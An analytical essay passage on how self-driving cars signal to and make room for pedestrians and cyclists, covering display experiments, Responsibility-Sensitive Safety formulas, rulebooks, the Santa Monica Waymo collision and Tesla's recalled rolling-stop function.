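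A car can still be assertive without penalising anyone. If it has a green light, it need not slow down for a person standing at the kerb, as long as it is ready to brake if she steps out. It then uses its right of way without adding danger to make her wait.

Another response is to leave penalties to the police. Suppose a pedestrian who obstructs traffic has a probability s of being fined, and the fine is as bad for her as losing F seconds. She does better to wait whenever s × F exceeds T. If the fine is as bad as losing an hour, the police need to catch only about one offender in 720 to make a 5-second wait the better choice. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the presence of a police officer cut the estimated probability of crossing from 38% to 16%. The officer intervened only half the time, and participants risked losing only the points for that delivery.

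Enforcement lets a court hear the pedestrian's side, which a car's software can't do. But it is fair only against people who have no right to hold up a car. A person on a zebra crossing isn't obstructing anybody, however many cars are waiting. Officers also can't be everywhere. If companies used their cars' cameras to report pedestrians instead, they would put people under surveillance on every street that robotaxis use.

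The remaining option is to accept the delay. On most streets it would be small, because few pedestrians want to spend their time blocking cars. On the busiest streets it could be serious, and Waymo has a point that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. If somebody steps out every 4 seconds and takes 5 seconds to clear the car's path, the car never gets through. Traffic lights solve this by giving pedestrians and cars separate turns, so the car doesn't have to frighten anyone to get through.

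Millard-Ball describes two ways planners could respond. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing in the pavements and cracking down on jaywalking. Or they could give the busiest streets to pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge of the district. The first would protect drivers' and passengers' time by making every pedestrian's journey longer, even for people who never tested a car. The second would require passengers to walk a short distance, which could be hard for some disabled people unless planners made exceptions for them.

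## Showing a pedestrian that the car will stop

A self-driving car that is going to give way has to let the pedestrian know. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* explains that, with a human driver, pedestrians can look for a wave, flashed headlights or eye contact as well as watching the car's speed. A robotaxi can communicate only through its movement and through displays on its outside, which researchers call external human–machine interfaces.

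Pedestrians and drivers may gesture to each other less than they think. *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports on 989 pedestrian interactions at junctions without signals in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 4% of the pedestrians and 3% of the drivers used a hand or head gesture, and drivers honked or flashed their lights in about 1% of cases. These figures are weak evidence about eye contact, because an observer on the pavement can easily miss a glance. But only 72% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle as they crossed, so a display on it would have been no use to the rest.

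An empty driver's seat seems to affect how people feel more than what they do. Merat and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a hidden or disguised human drove the car while a person behind a fake steering wheel slept or read a newspaper. Pedestrians did not feel comfortable or safe crossing in front of it. In a virtual-reality study by Merat's own project, people crossed in much the same way whether the driver was attentive, distracted or missing, but they rated risk and control worse in the last two cases. A courteous car would have to deal with that unease even if the unease never changed how anyone crossed.

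### Braking, stopping and setting off

*The Road Ahead* (Block, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people found a car's intentions easier to understand, and felt more confident, when it stopped gradually and further from pedestrians. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* treats late reactions as a sign of aggressive driving, and its simulated aggressive cars reacted to pedestrians much later than the others.

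Pedestrians take a while to notice gentle braking, though. A car that brakes from 30 mph at 2 metres per second squared needs nearly seven seconds to stop, and after the first second it is still travelling at about 25 mph. In another virtual-reality experiment that Merat and colleagues describe, people could cross between two approaching vehicles. When the second vehicle braked, 51% of crossings happened before it began to slow, 18% while it was slowing and 31% after it had stopped. Many people in the first group had probably just seen a big enough gap, since the gaps ranged from one to eight seconds. But nearly two-thirds of the crossings after braking began happened only once the vehicle had stopped.

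A developer could make the slowing more obvious by having the car brake harder at first. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, it slows to about 17 mph, compared with 21 mph under steady gentle braking. It can then ease off the brakes and stop within the same 45 metres. Stopping this way takes about two seconds longer, but the pedestrian may well set off sooner.

Where the car stops also matters. Ritchie, Law-Clucas and Watson (2024), in *How should human-driven and autonomous vehicles behave at a zebra crossing?*, ran six studies with computer-generated videos of human-driven and autonomous vehicles. Participants found it most acceptable for a vehicle to stop just behind the stop line. This finding seems to conflict with the advice to stop further away, but somebody rating a video judges whether the vehicle behaved properly, while a pedestrian has to decide whether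 to step out. A car that stops far short of the line may also look as if it has stopped for some other reason. Slowing early and stopping at the line would be consistent with both findings.

After stopping, the car should stay still. A car creeping forward could be easing up to the line or setting off, and a pedestrian can't tell which until it is closer. At walking pace, a car 3 metres away reaches her in about two seconds.

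Participants in the video studies generally accepted a vehicle that waited until the pedestrian had cleared the crossing, and they also accepted some that left earlier. That doesn't justify the behavior of the Waymo that startled Marc Schreiber, because people watching a video have no car behind them. The presence of other vehicles and the viewer's position also affected the ratings, but vehicle size made little difference.

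Ritchie and colleagues found that people judged autonomous vehicles slightly more harshly than learner drivers. This may be prejudice, but there is a reason to judge the vehicles more harshly. A learner who stops clumsily is only one driver and will probably improve with practice, while a whole fleet of robotaxis shares the same fault.

### Lights, words and symbols

The simplest display is a light bar across the windscreen or around the body, which pulses or sweeps when the car is yielding. Others show text, such as "WALK", or a symbol, such as a walking figure. A car can also project a message or a set of crossing stripes onto the road. People have to learn what a light bar means, however, and they can read text only if they are close enough and know the language. Projections are hard to see in bright sunlight.

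The wording of a message matters more than the hardware. "I have detected you" and "I am stopping" describe only the car itself. "You may cross" implies that the whole road is safe, including the next lane, where another driver may be approaching. No car can guarantee that, and a pedestrian who takes the message as permission may stop checking for traffic.

People on the street don't always draw this distinction. Merat and colleagues report interviews with 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland after a European trial of slow driverless vehicles. Overall, respondents preferred lights and beeps to text and speech, and the message they rated highest was that the vehicle had detected them. But detection alone is poor reassurance, since a car can detect somebody, predict that she will wait, and drive on.

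Waymo's display shows pedestrians that the car is yielding but doesn't give them permission to cross. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages for the LED dome on the roof of the company's Jaguars. Moving grey and white rectangles mean that the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means that somebody is crossing. According to SPEEDA Edge, a business information service, the symbol shows other drivers why the car has stopped, and Waymo did not want to sound authoritative.

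The yellow symbol may be more useful than the rectangles, because it could warn drivers in the next lane about a pedestrian hidden behind the stopped car. The rectangles are harder to interpret without an explanation, and they can't help somebody in Geoffrey Fowler's position, because the display can show that the car is yielding only if the driving policy already calls for yielding.

Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes a different kind of message, which warns passengers who are about to open a door that a cyclist or other road user is approaching. The cyclist doesn't have to notice or interpret anything, because the warning goes to the person who could cause the collision.

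### When the light comes on and the car keeps going

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested how people respond when a light that has always been accurate gives a wrong signal. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, could walk freely in a simulator at the University of Leeds, surrounded by a projected street. In each of 50 trials, a self-driving car came round a blind corner at 30 mph. In two-thirds of the ordinary trials it yielded, starting to brake 43 or 33 metres away and stopping 3 metres short of the participant.

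A white light band around the car pulsed in three-quarters of the trials in which the car yielded, and never when it drove on. The researchers told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without the light the car might or might not yield. For one group, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after.

As the designers intended, people stepped out earlier, trusted the car more and thought the situation less risky when the light was on. The published test results imply that the average gain in time was about 1.4 times its standard deviation across participants in the first group and 1.5 times in the second, which is a large effect. People also stepped out earlier with the early light than with the late one, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

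In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car didn't brake. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road as it passed. Some were more than a metre into the lane, so the simulated car hit them. Before the light misled them, the same people had been good at judging whether a car was stopping. In 636 earlier encounters with a car that drove on without a light, somebody was on the road as it passed only four times.

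The researchers excluded seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Excluding them lowers the earlier figure, but not by enough to explain the jump. A more serious limitation is that nobody could get hurt, so participants may have been bolder than they would be on a street. They also knew what the light meant, but people who had never had it explained might overlook it.

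In both failures, people used to the early light were no more likely to be on the road than people used to the late one, even though they had become used to acting before the car began to slow. In the first failure, 10 of the 28 people used to the early light were on the road, as were nine of the 25 used to the late one. When the researchers repeated the failure 13 trials later, none of the early-light group and five of the late-light group were on the road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early light had left people enough time to learn to check the car's speed before stepping out. That is plausible, but nobody predicted the result and the groups were small, so the experiment needs repeating.

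In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied repeated faults. They showed 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park. Participants imagined crossing an empty parking space in front of the car. A cyan light bar in the windscreen stayed steady while the car was driving itself, and swept from side to side if the car was going to turn towards the space and yield.

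The bar matched the car's movements in the first 18 videos but not in six of the next 18. In three of those six, the bar swept but the car drove straight past. In the other three, the bar stayed steady but the car turned into the space. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.75 after an introduction to the signals, 5.32 after the correct videos and 4.04 after the faulty ones. People's feeling of safety fell from 5.69 to 4.22.

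The effect sizes are given as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation a factor accounts for after the other factors are set aside. It was 0.40 for the changes in trust and 0.59 for the fall in perceived safety, both of which are large. No comparison group saw 36 correct videos, so boredom may have lowered the ratings, but probably not by this much. The car's turn indicator also flashed whenever the bar swept, so in one kind of fault an ordinary signal was wrong too.

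Older participants trusted the display more overall, at 5.17 compared with 4.29 for younger ones. The faults reduced trust in both groups, with no clear difference in how much, but older people's ratings of the display's usefulness fell less. Older people are also the most likely to suffer serious injuries, so it would be a particular concern if they followed a faulty display for longer on the street. The experiment can't show whether they would, since nobody had to step in front of a car.

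### A true signal, read by the wrong person

A display can mislead a pedestrian even when it works correctly. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph brakes gently for a man at a crossing, and a woman is waiting to cross 20 metres before its stopping point. The car's light comes on as it starts to brake, 25 metres before it reaches her, so she may think it is stopping for her. It then passes her at 20 mph with the light still on. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the failure they simulated could happen in real traffic through this kind of mix-up.

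The car's movement can cause the same mistake, because the car is slowing as it approaches her. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* describes an experiment in which cars slow near a pedestrian who can't be sure whether they are yielding to her or stopping for a red traffic light 34 metres further on. But if she watches the car for another second or two, she can see that it is still going too fast to stop for her, whereas the light on the car looks the same throughout.

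Companies have also chosen different signals. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that Ford used a blinking screen above the windscreen, Drive.ai showed English text on the sides of its vehicles, and Uber was exploring lights, sounds and projections. Waymo had no special signals at the time and was concentrating on preparing its software for unpredictable pedestrians. It later added its rectangles, which gave pedestrians another signal to learn.

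Coloured lights can also confuse pedestrians. The car in *Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* showed red while moving and green after it stopped. But drivers already associate a red light on a car with braking, so a pedestrian could take the red light to mean the car is slowing down. In one scenario the light stayed green for 5.7 seconds and turned red as the car moved off, so somebody who stepped out near the end would have had no warning.

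None of these lights help blind pedestrians, and a car's braking may not help them much either. Blind people in Transport Scotland's *Findings from stage 1 focus groups* felt especially vulnerable at zebra crossings. They pointed out that no sound confirms it is safe to cross, and that wind or roadworks can make crossing particularly difficult. Participants also found electric cars hard to hear. Block and colleagues note that few studies of self-driving cars have included people with impaired sight or hearing in noisy, busy places.

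A car could play a sound when it yields, but if three cars are approaching, a pedestrian needs to know which one made it. An audible signal at the crossing would be clearer if it controlled traffic in every lane, but a city can't install one everywhere people might want to cross.

### What people say after meeting driverless cars

Most experiments on displays use simulators or staged cars. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, instead interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate, all of whom had encountered the cars. Twenty-three described the driving as human-like or natural, and so treated the cars as ordinary ones. Seventeen said they responded to a vehicle's movements, and 16 thought displays were unnecessary because the cars already drove cautiously.

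However, 37 people supported screens showing symbols or text, and 18 supported lights. Twenty weren't sure whether the cars had detected them. One participant stopped for a driverless car while crossing at night because they didn't want to be hit. Nineteen said they were more cautious around the cars, so not everyone treated them as ordinary.

These counts show how many people brought up each point, and the interviewers probably encouraged people to suggest displays by asking about them directly. People who want a display also might not use it. In research described by Block and colleagues, pedestrians relied on the vehicle's behaviour rather than its display, yet still thought self-driving cars needed displays. Eight of Nordhoff's participants saw displays as a temporary way to build trust. If they are right, displays would matter most when robotaxis first arrive in a city, but that is also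 when the fewest people would understand them.

### Connecting the light to the brakes

Braking signals to a pedestrian and also makes the car less dangerous to her. Once the car has slowed to 10 mph, it can stop in less than 2 metres if it brakes hard, so it is much better able to avoid her if she misunderstands why it slowed and steps out. A light can be on while the car is still doing 30 mph, which gives her less reason to watch the car but no more protection from it.

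A light that the car's motion contradicts is worse than no light, because it leads people to step out in front of a car they would otherwise have waited for. Hensch's experiment suggests that repeated faults also make people trust the display less when it is right. Madigan, Mun Lee and Lyu (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, note that previous studies found displays led people to cross earlier and more often. Crossing earlier saves time if the car stops, but a misleading light also makes people cross earlier, so crossing times can hide the danger.

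A company can honestly use the car's movement to tell a pedestrian that the car is slowing and, once it has stopped, to promise that it will stay put until the pedestrian is clear. It can use a display to show that the car is yielding to somebody, but usually not to whom. The company can't promise that the road is safe to cross.

A company could make the display more reliable by letting it come on only when sensors detect that the car is braking. The light could then come on without any braking, as it did in the Leeds experiment, only if the sensors failed too. Pedestrians would get about a second less notice, but the late light in that experiment still helped people step out sooner than no light did. A front brake light would be a simple version. Nordhoff and colleagues mention earlier research in which participants preferred one because they expected it to show when a car was going to slow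 down. It could still mislead a pedestrian when the car was braking for somebody else, so the car would need to slow early enough for her to judge its speed without the light.

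## Passing a cyclist and driving past a school: care written as checkable rules

A cyclist can't see a light on the front of a car coming up behind him. He hears the car, but only learns how close it will pass when it does. How well the car treats him depends on how far back it follows, how much room it leaves when it overtakes, and how soon it pulls in again. Engineers can write rules about these distances that a computer can check, and an outsider can check them too, using a recording.

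### Following a cyclist

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. All three researchers worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, though somebody else may still drive into it.

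A car behind a cyclist needs enough room to stop even if he brakes hard and the car speeds up for a moment before it reacts:

safe distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed and u is the cyclist's. The car's response time is t, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, b is the least the car will brake, and B is the most the cyclist might brake. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

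Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and the cyclist at 5. The car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and can brake at 4. The cyclist can brake at 6. The safe distance is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 2.1, or about 18.3 metres. If the gap falls below this, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the road user in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, restates the guarantee as a theorem.

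The proof assumes that the cyclist never slows more sharply than B, but he might if he hits a pothole and falls. Developers could allow for this by assuming that he might stop instantly, which removes the last term of the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption for cars because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. With the same braking rate, it would add 75 metres to the gap behind a car doing 30 metres per second but only 2 metres behind this cyclist, so there is little reason not to make it for him.

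### How a safe pass can frighten someone

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two road users are too close both along the road and sideways. When a car draws level with a cyclist, the distance along the road is zero, so the danger depends only on the sideways gap. The minimum safe gap is the total distance the two might drift towards each other before correcting course, plus a small margin.

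Suppose a car and a cyclist are both going straight, and each might accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared for half a second, then correct at the same rate. Each would drift 25 centimetres, so with a margin of 10 centimetres, the safe sideways distance is 60 centimetres. These values are invented, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. The sideways formula does not include the car's forward speed, so a car allowed to pass 60 centimetres from a cyclist's elbow at 22 mph could also do so at 56 mph.

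The car can also pull in sharply after passing. Once it is in front, the cyclist needs room to stop. If he too responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and can brake at 4, and the car never brakes harder than 6, the formula gives a negative safe distance. The car could then return to the lane directly in front of his wheel, because it is going faster and will draw away. If he takes a full second to respond, the safe distance is 3.8 metres, still shorter than most cars.

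Staying behind the cyclist may not be pleasant for him either. If the car slows to his speed, its safe following distance falls to 5.2 metres, and he may well feel hurried by a car that close.

RSS deals with collisions and responsibility for them, so none of this is a mistake in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of the duty of care, that the car should not affect other road users at all, and rejected it because such a car would block traffic. Their reason probably holds for merging on a busy motorway, but it is weaker when a car squeezes past a cyclist it could have given more room by waiting a few seconds.

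### Scoring the clearance

The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Engineers can turn this into a rule using temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true always, eventually, or until something else happens. Here, the rule is that the car must always leave at least 1.5 metres while it is beside a cyclist.

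A computer can check whether a car kept this rule while overtaking a cyclist, and also score by how much it kept or broke it. It subtracts 1.5 metres from the clearance at each moment and keeps the smallest result. If the clearances are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.7 metres, the margins are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, so the score is −0.1 metres. A negative score means that the car broke the rule, and its size shows by how much. Using the average clearance would have hidden the lapse, because the average is 1.625 metres, which is above the minimum.

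The smallest margin is a sensible thing to measure, since one close moment is enough to frighten somebody, but it leaves out how long the car stayed close. A car that drives alongside a cyclist at 1.4 metres for ten seconds gets the same score as one that is that close only for an instant. The same pass might also fail if measured from the car's wing mirror but comply if measured from its bodywork. If the car's sensors can be wrong by 20 centimetres, its developers should have it aim for 1.7 metres to be sure of leaving 1.5.

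Temporal logic can also express a rule for pulling back in after a pass. A developer could require the car to stay out of the cyclist's path until its rear bumper is 10 metres ahead of the bicycle. If the car is moving 5 metres per second faster than the cyclist, it opens that gap in two seconds.

Cyclists may not feel comfortable when a car passes at 1.5 metres, and there is little evidence about how they feel when the car is self-driving. For a 2024 master's thesis at Delft, *A social driving style of highly automated vehicles from cyclists' perspective*, Dimitroulis surveyed 76 people about encounters at junctions without signals and on shared roads. They rated trust, safety and social behaviour highly when the car kept a steady speed or slowed down, gave priority to the cyclist and used an external display. Their belief that such cars obey traffic rules affected their ratings of safety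 and social behaviour more than the differences between the scenarios did.

The participants judged descriptions of situations rather than riding in them. They were mostly young, well-educated, frequent cyclists from the Netherlands, where drivers are used to bicycles. The main findings concern predictability and priority rather than distance, so they give a developer a reason to have the car move out early and hold its line, but not to choose a gap of 1.5 metres over 1.2 or 2. Dimitroulis notes that cyclists concentrate on the road ahead and rarely look over their shoulders, so a display would help least during an overtake.

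### Deciding which rule gives way

A road may be too narrow for the car to leave a cyclist 1.5 metres without crossing the centre line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, dealt with such conflicts between rules. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. A plan scores zero on a rule it follows, and higher the more badly it breaks the rule. When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two plans by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and ignores the rules below it.

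Suppose developers rank avoiding a collision first, then clearance, then staying on the right side of the centre line, and finally avoiding delay. The car comes up behind the cyclist and has three plans, none of which would cause a collision:

| Plan | Shortfall in clearance | Time over the centre line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Wait for a gap, then pass wide | 0 m | 7 s | 3 s |
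| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |

The planner rules out squeezing past because of the clearance, however much time it would save.

But under this ranking, the car would follow the cyclist for an hour if he kept going, because passing wide crosses the centre line and delay counts only when everything else is equal. If the developers swapped the last two rules, the car would cross the line to save one second. It would be better to add a rule just above the centre-line rule that counts only delay beyond, say, 30 seconds.

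British law has a similar exception that lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. The cyclist in this example is doing 11 mph, so the car would have to stay behind.

Passing wide also needs a lot of empty road. An overtake that starts 18 metres behind the cyclist and ends 10 metres ahead takes about seven seconds and covers about 70 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 70 metres in that time.

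Censi and colleagues tested how the order of the rules affects driving by planning paths for a Renault Zoe as it passed a stationary vehicle. They scored clearance by how far the narrowest gap fell short of a threshold, so passing the cyclist at 1.4 metres would score 0.1 on their rule. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed too close when the order was reversed. In both versions, not getting stuck behind an obstacle ranked above clearance, which is reasonable for a parked van but would be a poor rule for a moving cyclist.

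They also suggest that a car could learn the clearance threshold from data to adapt to local driving. They argue that this could not compromise safety, because the safety rules would still take priority. But if local drivers pass cyclists at 80 centimetres without hitting them, the car would learn that 80 centimetres is enough.

Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations, developed after public debate, should set safety and liability priorities and leave other choices to manufacturers. The clearance a car gives a cyclist could count as either a safety priority or a manufacturer's choice, since a 1-metre pass usually hurts nobody. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". A rule against scaring cyclists seems no harder to justify than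 that one.

### Bicycle lanes and car doors

When a Waymo pulls into a bicycle lane to pick somebody up, the company is in effect putting its passenger's convenience ahead of cyclists' use of the lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers cyclists little protection here, because it makes whoever approaches a stationary car from behind responsible for not hitting it. A rulebook could rank keeping the bicycle lane clear above sparing the passenger a short walk, with an exception for people who can't manage the walk.

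Doors add a more serious danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply their distances to every point of a car, including an open door. A cyclist who passes 80 centimetres from a stopped car has room until someone opens a door that sticks out by a metre. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second who takes one second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop. Waymo's exit warnings leave the passenger to decide whether to open the door. The car can reduce the danger by stopping where no cyclist will ride past its doors.

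Passengers are also at risk when getting out. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, in which a Waymo stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. According to the company, he opened the door while the car was going 35 mph and tried to leave before it had stopped. A police officer heard him say that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. On either account, a rule that keeps a car still after it touches someone needs an exception for someone trapped underneath.

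### The collision in Santa Monica

All the rules so far assume that the car can detect the person it should be careful around. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from between two cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30am and was driving away empty. It turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked, but its front-right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with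 minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable because it draws on video from the school and the car. Either way, the girl was hard to see until she was almost in the car's path.

Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the company also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed.

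The comparison is plausible. Suppose the car took half a second to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. To slow to 6 mph by impact, it must have begun to respond when the girl was about 7.4 metres away. A human who braked just as hard but took 0.3 seconds longer to respond would have hit her at 14 mph. But peer review of the model doesn't show whether Waymo applied it correctly here, since the company published the figure only five days after the crash.

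The more important weakness is that Waymo compared reactions "in this same situation", which seems to include driving at 17 mph. A careful person who had noticed the school, the time of day and the queue might already have been going more slowly. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 mph to 6, and 15², or 225, for stopping from 15 mph. If the car had been going 15 mph, the girl had appeared at the same distance, and the car had responded and braked in the same way, it would have stopped in time.

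Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies self-driving cars, criticised Waymo's openness with its data but defended its speed. He told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph. A human driving at that speed, with the slower response estimated above, would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Waymo's car probably did better than many human drivers would have, though that is a lower standard than matching a careful driver.

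NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children nearby. The investigation also covers posted speed limits and what Waymo did after the impact. In September 2026, the NTSB's page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Straits Times report on a separate NHTSA inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

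### How slowly to pass parked cars

With a half-second response and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car doing 17 mph needs about 7.9 metres to stop. The response takes up 3.8 metres of that and the braking takes up 4.1. The table applies the same assumptions to other speeds, with a child who comes into view 7.4 metres ahead:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
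| 10 mph | 3.7 m | stops in time |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | stops in time |
| 17 mph | 7.9 m | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 22 mph |

No speed above zero is safe for every child, since one could step out a metre in front of the bumper. But a car at 10 mph can stop for anyone who appears at least 4 metres ahead, while at 17 mph it would barely slow before hitting a child who appeared at that distance. An extra metre of room at the side also helps, because a child running at 3 metres per second takes a third of a second to cover it, and a car at 17 mph travels 2.5 metres in that time.

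Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not suddenly cut in front of it. Otherwise, they argue, the car would have to assume the worst about every hidden place and could hardly drive. They have a point, because many city streets are lined with parked cars, and a fleet that crept past all of them at 10 mph would be a nuisance.

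But that assumption is poor beside a school at half past eight in the morning. RSS allows the assumed top speed of hidden road users to vary by place, so a regulator could require cars near schools to allow for a running child. Waymo's car had just stopped outside the school, and NHTSA lists other children and a crossing guard nearby, so there were plenty of clues that a child might run out.

A self-driving car can often detect signs of a hazard even when it can't detect the hazard itself. In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat that had been under the car for several seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times, a woman was crouching beside the car to lure the cat out. Even if no sensor could detect the cat, a person crouching next to a stationary car is a good reason not to set off.

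*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked for a much blunter rule. They want Waymo to offer no rides during school pick-up and drop-off because its cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Anyone could check whether Waymo complied, but children might be no safer if parents and commuters rode with human drivers who speed instead.

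A narrower rule could require cars to stay at or below 10 mph beside a line of stationary vehicles near a school at those times. In temporal logic, the Waymo would have scored −7 mph on this rule, because it was travelling at 17 mph. Five queuing cars take up perhaps 35 metres, so passing them at 10 mph would have taken only about three seconds longer, and the Waymo had no passenger to delay.

The rule would have to depend on where children are rather than on road signs. The collision happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rises to 25. The Waymo may have obeyed both limits, since ordinary acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the few metres after the sign.

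## Tesla's rolling stops and speed settings

A car must stop completely before the line at a stop sign, which is one of the easiest driving rules to check. In October 2020, Tesla sent some of its cars software designed to let them break this rule when it detected nobody nearby.

Tesla sold the software, then still labelled a beta version, as Full Self-Driving, but it is driver assistance, so these Teslas were not self-driving cars in the sense that a Waymo is. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, and is legally responsible for how the car is driven.

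### Seven conditions for not stopping

At an all-way stop, every road into the intersection has a stop sign, and drivers normally go in the order they arrive. Tesla's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), explains that a car could roll through one only if all of these conditions held:

- the function was enabled in the software's profile settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
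- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

Otherwise it came to a complete stop. The driver also had to select a profile named "Assertive", according to Motor Authority. The alternatives were Chill and Average.

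Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. In early February it began sending out a software update that disabled the function, so no car had to go back to a garage.

The wording of the list leaves gaps. The software had to decide which pedestrians were "relevant", and a man standing on the kerb looking at his phone might not have counted. The fourth condition mentions only moving cars, so read literally, it would have let a Tesla roll through in front of a driver who had stopped and was waiting for his turn.

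### Nobody detected and nobody there

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues". He explained that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians (Insurance Journal, 2022). One supporter, quoted by The Next Web, said Tesla designed it this way to make the ride more comfortable when no one was there.

There is a decent argument for rolling stops. Stop signs make drivers look before they enter an intersection, and a car with cameras on all sides already monitors its surroundings. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in less than 2 metres. Most human drivers roll through too, so the driver behind may expect it. If the intersection really is empty, nobody has to wait or step back.

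The law has no such exception. Most American states require a full stop, The Drive points out. The function worked as intended, but NHTSA replied that federal law prohibits selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", Fierce Electronics reports. If an intersection is safe to roll through, the road authority can replace its stop signs with yield signs, which would give every driver the same permission and leave the decision with a public body.

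The more important objection is that the software could act only on what it detected. Suppose cars with this function approach all-way stops a million times with all the other conditions met, and one pedestrian is nearby 5% of the time, or 50,000 times. If the software misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the cars stop 49,950 times and roll through 50 times with a pedestrian nearby. Both rates are invented, but if each of the 53,822 recalled cars met two such stops a day, they would reach a million in just over nine days.

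Most of those 50 people would come to no harm, because the car is moving slowly and they or the driver would probably notice in time. A full stop wouldn't protect all of them, since a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian can stop at the line and then set off towards her. But a two-second stop gives her time to walk 2.8 metres, perhaps out from behind a parked van, and gives the driver two more seconds to notice her.

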